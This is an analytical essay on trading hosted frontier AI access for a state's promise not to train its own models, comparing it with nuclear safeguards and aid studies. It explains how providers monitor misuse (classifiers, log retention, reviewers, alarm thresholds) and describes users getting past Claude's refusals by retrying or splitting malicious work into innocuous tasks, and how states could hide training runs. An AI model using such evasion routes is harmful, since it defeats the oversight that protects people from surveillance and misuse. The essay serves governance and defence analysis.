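This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a self-respecting country must train its own frontier model. It is a weaker defence of hosted access on a single supplier's terms. Fuel importers can choose among several sellers and keep a year's supply in the reactor. The Netherlands can withhold its machines in return. Britain's minister had this kind of mutual dependence in mind when talking about technologies that others cannot do without. A country with no such technology has to rely on having several suppliers or on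 buying jointly with other countries. The American government has an interest in this too. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June order worked against the government's own campaign to export American AI.

Another reply is that hosted access may meet poorer countries' needs better than a national model would. A government with a small budget might train a weak model that few people use, or it could buy cheap access to a strong one and spend the rest on nurses, connections and training. Even rich countries spend too little on helping people use AI. Canada's government aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), so most of that work still lies ahead. Valentin quotes the French audit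 court's finding that the state had barely carried out its plans to train people and spread AI through the economy.

A national model would not necessarily free a country from foreign suppliers either. British groups are developing their own models, but none available in Britain competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to *Who pulls the plug?*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If Britain cannot close the gap quickly, a much poorer state is unlikely to. It would do better to adapt an open-weight model for its most essential services and buy hosted access for the rest.

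For such a state, cheap access may well be worth a promise not to do something it could not afford anyway. But a bargain can be sensible to accept and still have unfair terms. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer examined deals that benefit both sides but take unfair advantage of the weaker one, such as a rescue at an extortionate price. A poor state's promise might still bind it decades after it could afford to train its own models, so it could reasonably refuse a permanent commitment even if it would accept a five-year one.

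## Monitoring use and verifying restraint

A supplier in a hosted bargain has to check whether anyone in the recipient state is misusing the model and whether the state is keeping its promise of restraint. The provider's logs of requests and answers are good evidence of misuse, but they contain almost nothing about a secret training run on other computers. At most, they might include an engineer's request for help with the training software, or the bulk requests a customer would need to send for distillation.

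### What nuclear safeguards check

A state under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Operators keep accounts in which opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, should come to zero. IAEA inspectors check these accounts, measure a sample of the material, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.

The IAEA plans this work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could make a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would first need further enrichment.

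Accounting works best for things inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If measurements are off by 1 percent, the accounts can be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen anything. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras and frequent measurements.

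Accurate records of declared material do not rule out a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued enrichment, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response. Inspectors now also study satellite images and wipe surfaces for tiny particles of uranium, but they still depend on tips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and that the IAEA's inspections followed. The agency cannot punish a state itself, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

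| Nuclear safeguards | Closest AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material | Declared AI chips | Fairly well; both are physical, and few companies make the chips |
| Accounts that should balance | A register of chips and their locations | Partly; it covers where a chip is but not what it computes |
| Significant quantity | A limit on the computing used in training | Poorly; proposals differ a thousandfold |
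| Seals, cameras and inspections | The same in data centres, plus checks on the computations | Well in principle, but most of the system does not exist |
| Particle samples | None | Training produces heat and an electricity bill, but no telltale residue |

The same chip can serve a hospital and train a forbidden model on the same day, so inspectors would need to know how each chip had been used, which a chip register would not show. A register also would not reveal a stolen copy of a model's weights.

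The limit itself is also less settled for AI than for nuclear material. Critics have argued that the significant quantity, eight kilograms for plutonium, should be several times smaller, but proposed limits on AI training vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them, and the four that set a ceiling on training put it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now.

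### How a provider monitors use

Monitoring starts with the customer's identity. A provider can check a company's registration and payment details. Anthropic lets API customers decide whether to pass on an identifier for each person who uses their software, and advises scrambling it to protect privacy. Identity checks can also be evaded. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and criminals used an API key stolen from a genuine customer for about three weeks.

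Automated classifiers are programs that score requests and answers for signs of danger. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request or answer, the system can block the request or send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions.

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a question, hoping one gets through, or divide an espionage campaign into pieces that look routine. For this reason, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep requests to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, along with the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, and also applies to customers who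 reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

Human review is the fourth step. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the retained conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. The provider can then suspend the account, warn victims and share what it learned with other companies or the authorities.

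### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which users used Claude models for espionage, propaganda and surveillance. It links these users, with varying confidence, to the governments of China, Iran, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Mali. The company banned the accounts it found but reported mixed results from its filters.

In one Chinese case, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Claude refused when two Iranian units, with 16 accounts between them, openly asked for profiles of people, but it often helped them build surveillance software. It also refused nine of another Iranian user's ten plainly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

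A ban may achieve little once the recipient has what it needs. In Mali, a consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The service runs the system on its own computers with other models, so Anthropic's ban ended the design help but did not stop the system. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had moved to open-source models when enforcement became too troublesome.

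Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of this kind on Fable or Mythos models. The models' stronger filters may partly explain this. But Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for about 18 days, so there was little time for anyone to misuse it or for investigators to notice.

Hacking cases provide a larger sample. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all the banned accounts, let alone the ones Anthropic missed.

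OpenAI has reported similar bans. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian one. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator that used more than one company's models, so each provider could see only part of the operation.

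These reports show that providers catch some state-linked users, but not what fraction, because nobody knows how many go undetected. The companies publishing them also have an interest in looking vigilant, though Anthropic's admissions about its filters make its report more believable.

Such bans would be harder to decide on under a peaceful-uses bargain, because the security service at fault might belong to a government that signed it. Anthropic could close an Iranian unit's accounts without hesitation because it does not serve Iran. Under a bargain, the supplier would have to decide whether to suspend one office or report a breach by the whole state. The agreement would also have to define misuse, because a government may consider monitoring dissidents to be ordinary police work.

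### False alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests raises 990 true alarms. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless requests, it raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

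A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would clear 240 in an eight-hour shift. The provider would need about 4,200 reviewers every day, and nearly all the requests they read would come from innocent people.

A second, slower classifier could reduce the number of alarms that need review. If it kept 95 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, about 940 true alarms and 10,000 false ones would remain, which 46 reviewers could handle. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both confuse toxicology homework with work on poisons, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

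Counting alarms by account may help more. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million accounts that each send 100 a day, and 50 of those accounts send all the harmful requests, 20 each. If the provider investigates every account with at least five alarms in a day, it will catch nearly all 50. An honest account gets one false alarm every ten days on average, and its chance of getting five or more in one day is about 7 in 100 million. Across 10 million accounts, the provider would investigate an average of less than one honest customer a day.

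In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because vaccine researchers and security engineers routinely ask suspicious questions as part of their work. If one account in 10,000 belongs to someone like that and triggers the rule every day, the provider will have about 1,000 innocent accounts to investigate along with the 50 guilty ones. A careful offender could also evade the rule by spreading the 1,000 harmful requests over 1,000 accounts. To link those accounts, the provider would have to compare their contents, payments or habits over time, which is the best reason to keep logs.

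How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. Fable 5 can flag requests fairly often, because an honest user who is wrongly flagged may only get an answer from a weaker model. Wrongly suspending a hospital network would be an undeserved cut-off, and the risk of such cut-offs made recipients in the worked example reluctant to sign. A sensible agreement would let the provider block a request or freeze a single account at once, but require human review and a hearing before it suspended a whole country.

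### Keeping a government's requests confidential

Monitoring has a drawback even for honest governments, because it exposes confidential information. A finance ministry that asks a model to compare ways of devaluing the currency reveals its thinking before it has made a decision. A defence ministry's requests could reveal which weapons it lacks. Nuclear inspectors also learn sensitive information, such as how much uranium a plant holds, but they do not read a cabinet's draft policies.

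Storing the logs in the recipient's own country would not fully solve this. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored. A recipient would therefore want the company to be unable to read the logs.

Private companies had a similar worry about Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule had led firms such as Microsoft to restrict their use of the models. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems meant to find patterns of misuse without letting their staff read the content.

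OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they raise an alarm, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can act on it. The customer sees the full alarm and may choose to share more with OpenAI.

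Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design in which the customer can store the logs in its cloud account. The alarms go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would work poorly for a bargain between states, because if a recipient's intelligence service misused the model, the alarm would go to that service's own government. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and its power to enforce its terms continued to apply to exempt customers.

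Processing that the provider's staff cannot read still allows automated detection but prevents most human review. With the invented numbers, a provider that could not read the alarms left after the second classifier would have to act on all of them or none. If it acted on all, it would be wrong almost eleven times for each time it was right. OpenAI reserves the right to retain and read a customer's flagged content when it needs to investigate severe risks, but it promises to notify that customer in writing first. Honest customers would welcome that notice, but it would also give a guilty customer time to stop.

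These systems also protect mainly against access by the provider's staff and exposure through stored records. The model normally has to process a request in readable form, so a government that feared secret copying during processing would need stronger protection in the chips.

Another remedy is to give the supplier only statistics, such as the number of requests and alarms per account. The five-alarm rule requires only these, so they would be enough to catch crude and repeated misuse. They would not distinguish a laboratory that studies poisons from someone planning to use one, or expose a project whose individual steps all look harmless. Totals can also reveal plans, for example when a trade ministry suddenly asks many more questions about tariffs. The supplier could add random noise to the figures to hide any single account's activity, but this would also hide a single offender.

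The third possibility is a neutral auditor, who would hold the keys, read only flagged material and tell the supplier whether there had been a breach. The IAEA offers a political precedent, since its inspectors must keep what they learn confidential and a state can object to a particular inspector. An auditor who served several providers might detect more than any one of them, because the auditor could follow a user who divided work between models.

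But the auditor would be too slow to stop an intrusion. It would also hold flagged requests from many governments, so intelligence services would want to break into it. The provider's automatic systems should probably handle blocking, while the auditor makes the slower decision about whether a state has broken its promise. Some misuse would get through in the meantime, but a recipient could accept this arrangement without showing its drafts to a foreign company.

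### Checking declared data centres

For the second task, inspectors have to examine computing that the provider does not host. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by an Oxford research group in 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case in which developers could spread training over many small sites, algorithms would improve fast, and armies and intelligence services would be among the users. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

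The scheme depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a set of data. It reveals nothing about the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that nobody has changed it.

1. Equipment in the recipient's data centre produces commitments for the code, data and models it handles.
2. The recipient later sends selected data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
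3. Computers there check the data against the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

This system would let a state prove that it had trained only permitted models, without showing them to a rival. Inspectors would also have to watch the hardware for unmonitored cables or chips that bypassed the system.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues estimate that developers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace much of the existing stock. These mechanisms might also require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and each government would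 have to make sure that the other side's chips contained no hidden functions.

These estimates assume that governments want the system to work, and they cover sites that a state has declared or inspectors have found. In safeguards terms, they address the accounting half of the task.

### Finding a secret training run

To find undeclared sites, inspectors would look for buildings, electricity use, purchases and informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records may reveal an undeclared one. Inspectors could also search declared data centres for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, could be ready in under a year.

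Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site could be before these methods failed. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. Its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container.

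Their satellite evidence comes from a small test of one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The test shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that hid its cooling equipment might conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger would be difficult to hide.

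What a hidden site could accomplish depends on the agreed limit. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual training format. The times below assume it achieves 40 percent of that in practice.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Likely to be found if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No |
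| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

Inspectors would have a good chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because a state would need an enormous site to exceed it within a year. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴, which a site that resembles a supermarket could exceed in a month. The stricter limit offers more safety if states obey it, but it is much harder to verify. A state could also train across several small linked sites, though more slowly.

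Electricity records would also produce false alarms. According to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to visit them all. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses, such as large shops, use about as much power as the smallest of these. Few governments would let inspectors into all of those businesses because of their electricity use alone.

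Secret training becomes easier to hide over time because it needs less power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips perform about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If training to the same capability also needs only a third as much computing as the year before, as the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, the power required falls by a factor of 4.8 a year and by about 110 in three years. A run that takes a 10-megawatt site today would then fit into a shipping container. Inspectors could lower the limit to keep up, but the sites would soon be too small for them to find.

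Tracing chips from the factory may therefore work better than searching for buildings. Because so few companies make the chips, an agency could follow new ones from production to a declared data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better research could account for much of the rest but might leave around a million untraced. That would be enough for many secret sites, although nobody has shown that any one state holds a large share of the untraced chips.

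Detection need not be certain to deter cheating. In the worked example's starting case, a recipient kept its promise if the chance of detection was at least 40 percent. If a state needed three years to gather chips, build a site and train a model, inspectors with a 16 percent chance of finding the project each year would have a 41 percent chance overall. But they would have to find it before the model was finished, because after that the state could copy the weights elsewhere. Even certain detection did not deter the state in the example that could train frontier models.

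Verification is easiest when the recipient has very few chips, because inspectors can compare its chip imports with the chips in its few data centres. A country with hundreds of thousands of chips, its own chip industry and secret military sites could hide far more. Such a country would probably ask to inspect the supplier in return, and the supplier would have to decide how much of its own computing to expose.

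## What statistical studies say about nuclear assistance and restraint

Even if a supplier could verify restraint perfectly, it would still want to know whether the bargain had caused it. Nuclear history offers the best available evidence, because suppliers have signed thousands of agreements on peaceful nuclear technology since the 1950s, while only a few states have tried to build weapons. Political scientists have reached conflicting conclusions about whether there is a connection between these agreements and attempts to build weapons.

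Some of the conflict comes from treating two effects as one. Help with reactors and training may make a state more able to build a weapon, but the prospect of that help, or the fear of losing it, may also make the state less willing to try. Most studies compare only whether states that received help started more weapons programmes than other states, which combines both effects. If the two were equally strong, such a study would find no difference, even though both were real.

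### The selection problem

Suppliers did not give nuclear aid at random. A government that secretly wants a weapon has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so aid and weapons programmes may appear together even if the aid had no effect. Suppliers may also prefer to help states they trust, which would make aid look like a cause of restraint.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states are ambitious and the other 80 are content without weapons. Eight of the ambitious states (40 percent) start a weapons programme, and none of the content states does. Aid goes to 40 states and has no effect on which states start a programme.

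| | If ambitious states seek aid most eagerly | If suppliers favour states they trust |
|---|---|---|
| States with aid | 15 ambitious, 25 content | 5 ambitious, 35 content |
| Weapons programmes among them | 6 (15 percent) | 2 (5 percent) |
| States without aid | 5 ambitious, 55 content | 15 ambitious, 45 content |
| Weapons programmes among them | 2 (3 percent) | 6 (10 percent) |

A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that aid makes weapons programmes more than four times as likely in the first case and half as likely in the second. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing states with similar wealth, enemies, allies and other characteristics. This works only for differences that someone has measured, and nuclear ambitions are hard to measure because governments rarely disclose them.

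### Cooperation agreements

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used data on more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received more peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

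The theory behind this is that aid gives scientists and officials nuclear skills, and they then become curious about weapons or see a use for their skills in making them. If so, aid increases a country's desire for weapons as well as its ability to build them.

Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, contains an earlier version of the analysis. Fuhrmann estimated that each additional agreement raised a state's yearly risk of starting a weapons programme by about 11 percent, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. Each agreement also raised the risk of acquiring a weapon by 8 or 12 percent, depending on which of two published lists of weapons programmes Fuhrmann used. Having a long-standing rival had a far larger effect, making the risk of starting a programme nearly ten times as high.

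In this type of model, the 11 percent increase in risk per agreement compounds. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when, according to one of the lists, it began a weapons programme. Fuhrmann put the increase in its risk at 88 percent, which is eight times 11, but with compounding it should be about 130 percent. Fifty extra agreements would make the risk more than 180 times as high, which is hard to believe, so the effect presumably weakens as the number of agreements grows.

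The estimate also depends heavily on which other variables are in the model. Without them, each agreement adds only about 2 percent to the risk, probably because rich American allies such as Japan, Italy and Belgium signed a great many agreements and never started a programme in these years. Controlling for their wealth and security is sensible, but there are very few cases to do it with. One of the two lists has only 13 programmes that began in 1950 or later, and the model that produced the 11 percent had 12 explanatory variables, so one or two countries could change the result a good deal.

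Fuhrmann tried to rule out the possibility that states already interested in weapons had sought more agreements. The dissertation first predicted each state's number of agreements from factors including its energy needs, the oil price and whether its neighbours were importing nuclear technology. It then used the predicted number instead of the real one, and the link with weapons programmes remained. This method requires that the predictors affect weapons programmes only through the agreements. That may be true of the oil price, but the predictors also included rivalry with a superpower, existing nuclear resources and NPT membership. Any of these could directly affect a government's interest in weapons.

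Fuhrmann's companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), examined why suppliers sign such agreements. Suppliers mostly helped allies, enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies, and concern about the spread of weapons explained very little. The dissertation found that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, while states that had renounced weapons by treaty were less likely to receive it. Suppliers were often not making the exchange that Article IV describes, so the period is a poor test of the peaceful-uses bargain.

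Four scholars responded to *Spreading Temptation* in the same journal the following year (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already studied a much narrower kind of help in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He called it "sensitive" assistance, meaning large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with designing weapons or building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Only 12 countries had received any, and they were more likely to acquire weapons.

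Fuhrmann's dissertation tested sensitive and ordinary assistance together. Sensitive assistance made a state about six to eight times as likely to acquire a weapon in a given year, but it had no consistent effect on whether states started a weapons programme. Ordinary agreements still affected both outcomes. If these estimates are right, banning the export of enrichment plants removes the most direct help with building a weapon but not the temptation that comes from ordinary training and reactors.

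Hymans (2011) argued that civilian help may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. This could happen if, for example, physicists who train abroad stay there. If many do, a count of agreements is a bad measure of what the recipient has learned.

### The IAEA's own aid

The IAEA's aid programme allows a more careful comparison because it covers many kinds of work. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the programme's projects from 1972 to 2000 and separated those on the nuclear fuel cycle from the rest. Fuel-cycle projects helped states find uranium, make reactor fuel, and design or run reactors, but did not include enrichment or reprocessing, which the agency decided in 1977 not to support. The other projects were in fields such as medicine, farming and industry.

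States with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme. A typical state with the average number of projects, 0.7, had a 0.14 percent chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the chance was more than five times as high but still only 0.75 percent. For a state with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

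Separating projects by type helps with one part of the selection problem. States with weapons programmes had many more fuel-cycle projects than other states, but slightly fewer in medicine and industry. General enthusiasm for nuclear technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have led to more projects of every kind. A state that already wanted weapons would also have chosen fuel-cycle projects, though, so Brown and Kaplow looked at which came first.

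Brown and Kaplow found that states with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to start a weapons programme up to three years later, although the three-year result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For states that already had a programme, the number of projects three years earlier had no clear connection with whether they continued it. They concluded that aid probably encouraged some states to start, and that states with programmes then sought out the aid most useful to them. But a government may want a weapon for much longer than three years before it formally starts work, so the ambition could still have come before the aid.

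When Brown and Kaplow added IAEA projects to the analysis, neither the agreements Fuhrmann studied nor the sensitive transfers Kroenig studied had a clear effect. They acknowledge that this was not a full test of either theory. Their data begin in 1972 and miss the Israeli, Chinese and French programmes. They also counted every year a state had a programme, whereas Fuhrmann counted only its start.

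### Power reactors

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses a different measure, whether a state had a nuclear power station. Between 1954 and 2000, states with an operating power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17 percent of years, compared with 0.25 percent for other states. Including reactors under construction reverses the order, with 0.51 percent for states with reactors and 0.20 percent for the rest.

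These percentages are based on only 15 weapons programme starts. One was in a state with an operating reactor, and four were in states with a reactor either operating or under construction. Whether reactors look dangerous or harmless in the raw figures therefore depends on whether the three cases with a reactor only under construction are counted. One of the three appears to be Iran, which began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq, while its reactor project was dormant.

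Miller then estimated nine models, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of other variables. None showed a clear effect in either direction, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative. In one of the other two, a state with a reactor had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme after Miller allowed for wealth and industry. An industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so the results are evidence against a large effect but don't rule out a moderate one.

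Miller agrees that an energy programme makes a weapon technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects offset this. First, reactors attract attention. In a set of 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, those of states with energy programmes underestimated the weapons effort 15 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for states without them. But assessments of states with energy programmes overestimated the effort 48 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the others. American intelligence seems to have been more suspicious of states with energy programmes rather than better informed about them.

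A state with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions, because it usually depends on foreign fuel and equipment. States that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those that pursued weapons without one. Miller thinks the threat of losing supplies helped to restrain Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, but calls these easy cases because all four were friendly to the United States.

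The selection problem also applies here. Suppliers might have refused reactors to the states they feared most, which would make reactors look safer than they are. Miller found that the United States tried this with Libya and Iran but succeeded only with Libya. States with energy programmes were also more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, which may have made them feel less need for their own weapons. Miller included alliances in some of the models, but no model can include every reason a government might want a weapon.

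Miller's findings do not necessarily contradict Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separated agreements by type and found that those on nuclear energy were associated with more weapons programmes. Miller points out that more than 20 of the countries that signed such agreements never began to build a power reactor. They may have gained some knowledge from co-operation, but they had no power stations whose fuel a supplier could cut off. It is plausible that knowledge a recipient can keep increases the risk of a weapons programme, while a service that a supplier can interrupt reduces it.

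### Whether the treaty itself restrains

Studies of aid cannot show what a promise of aid achieves before the aid is delivered. Studies of the NPT come a little closer to showing this, because a state that joins the treaty gives up weapons and receives the promise in Article IV. The selection problem mainly makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because a state that never wanted weapons loses nothing by signing. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

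In Fuhrmann's dissertation, the result of the raw comparison depends on which list of weapons programmes is used. With one list, signatories had about a 90 percent lower risk of starting a programme, but with the other the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The lists differ, for example, on Romania, where one records a weapons programme in the 1980s, when the country was already a member. Brown and Kaplow found no clear effect of membership, and warned that they had not accounted for why states join. According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation (2016), most studies that explain restraint by security, alliances or economics find the treaty irrelevant or marginal.

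Fuhrmann and Lupu addressed the reasons for joining more directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' records with other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. After adjusting for this, they found that members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence that the treaty restrains states, although a government can be willing to join treaties in general and still want a bomb.

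Even if the treaty works, Article IV may not be the reason. Members also accept inspections and risk sanctions if they cheat. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains the regime as a deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to keep its own partners from acquiring nuclear weapons if the other did the same. On that account, many recipients gave up weapons because both main suppliers wanted them to, and help with reactors was at most a consolation. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China, with hosted access as an extra incentive for other countries.

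In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, draws a similar conclusion from history. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. He mentions peaceful assistance only as something that spread the ability to build weapons in the early years.

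There is some evidence that nuclear aid helped persuade states to sign the NPT. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, found that states with American nuclear co-operation agreements tended to join the treaty sooner. But the United States signed many of these agreements with friendly states, which had other reasons to do as it asked. Signing also did not guarantee restraint, since several states, including Iraq and Iran, signed the treaty and pursued weapons anyway.

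None of these studies isolates the effect of promising help in return for restraint. That would require comparing states that received a firm offer with similar states that received none, and suppliers have never made offers in a way that allows this comparison.

### What could carry over to hosted access

The finding that aid makes weapons easier to build probably applies only partly to hosted AI access. Fuhrmann's explanation depends on people learning by running reactors and handling nuclear material. A civil servant who uses a hosted model to draft letters learns almost nothing about how to train one. The risk is greater in a country whose engineers could distil the model or use it to help write their own training software. Rented compute is closer to the aid Fuhrmann studied, because it gives engineers practice in training models.

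Brown and Kaplow's results suggest that suppliers should consider the type of help as well as the amount. The IAEA can send a hospital a radiotherapy machine without helping anyone find uranium. The uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate, so a supplier that wanted to copy the IAEA's distinction would have to offer narrow models, such as ones for medicine or weather forecasting.

Miller's argument about dependence seems more promising for hosted access, since a supplier can interrupt the service but cannot take back a scientist's training. However, the threat of a cut-off worked in the nuclear case partly because reactors are hard to replace. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A recipient of hosted access can switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, so the threat would usually be weaker.

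Miller was already worried about competition among nuclear suppliers. American companies had won only four of the 60 reactors then under construction, and a buyer that disliked American terms could turn to Russia. Miller therefore advised the United States not to insist that customers publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing, and instead to use quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to keep them from pursuing either. An AI supplier might likewise offer access on easy terms and later use its customers' dependence as leverage. It would keep more customers, but they would rightly suspect that the real conditions were still to come.

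Hosted access to AI models would mostly not bring the extra scrutiny that Miller describes. Intelligence agencies could watch a reactor programme's construction sites, imports and scientists, but hosted access would give them none of these to watch. A state that accepted it would therefore attract more attention only if the agreement also opened its data centres to inspectors.

The effect sizes, 11 percent in Fuhrmann and 40 percent in Miller, should not carry over at all to a promise not to train AI models above a set capability. In Miller's data, states started nuclear weapons programmes about once in every 400 country-years. A bomb earns no money and risks sanctions or attack, whereas companies train AI models because they expect to sell them. The temptation to break the promise would therefore be much more common, at least among states with enough chips.

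An AI bargain would have the same selection problem from the start. The first states to sign would probably be American allies and countries with no plans to train frontier models. After five years they would have a perfect record of restraint, and the supplier would be tempted to credit the bargain for it.

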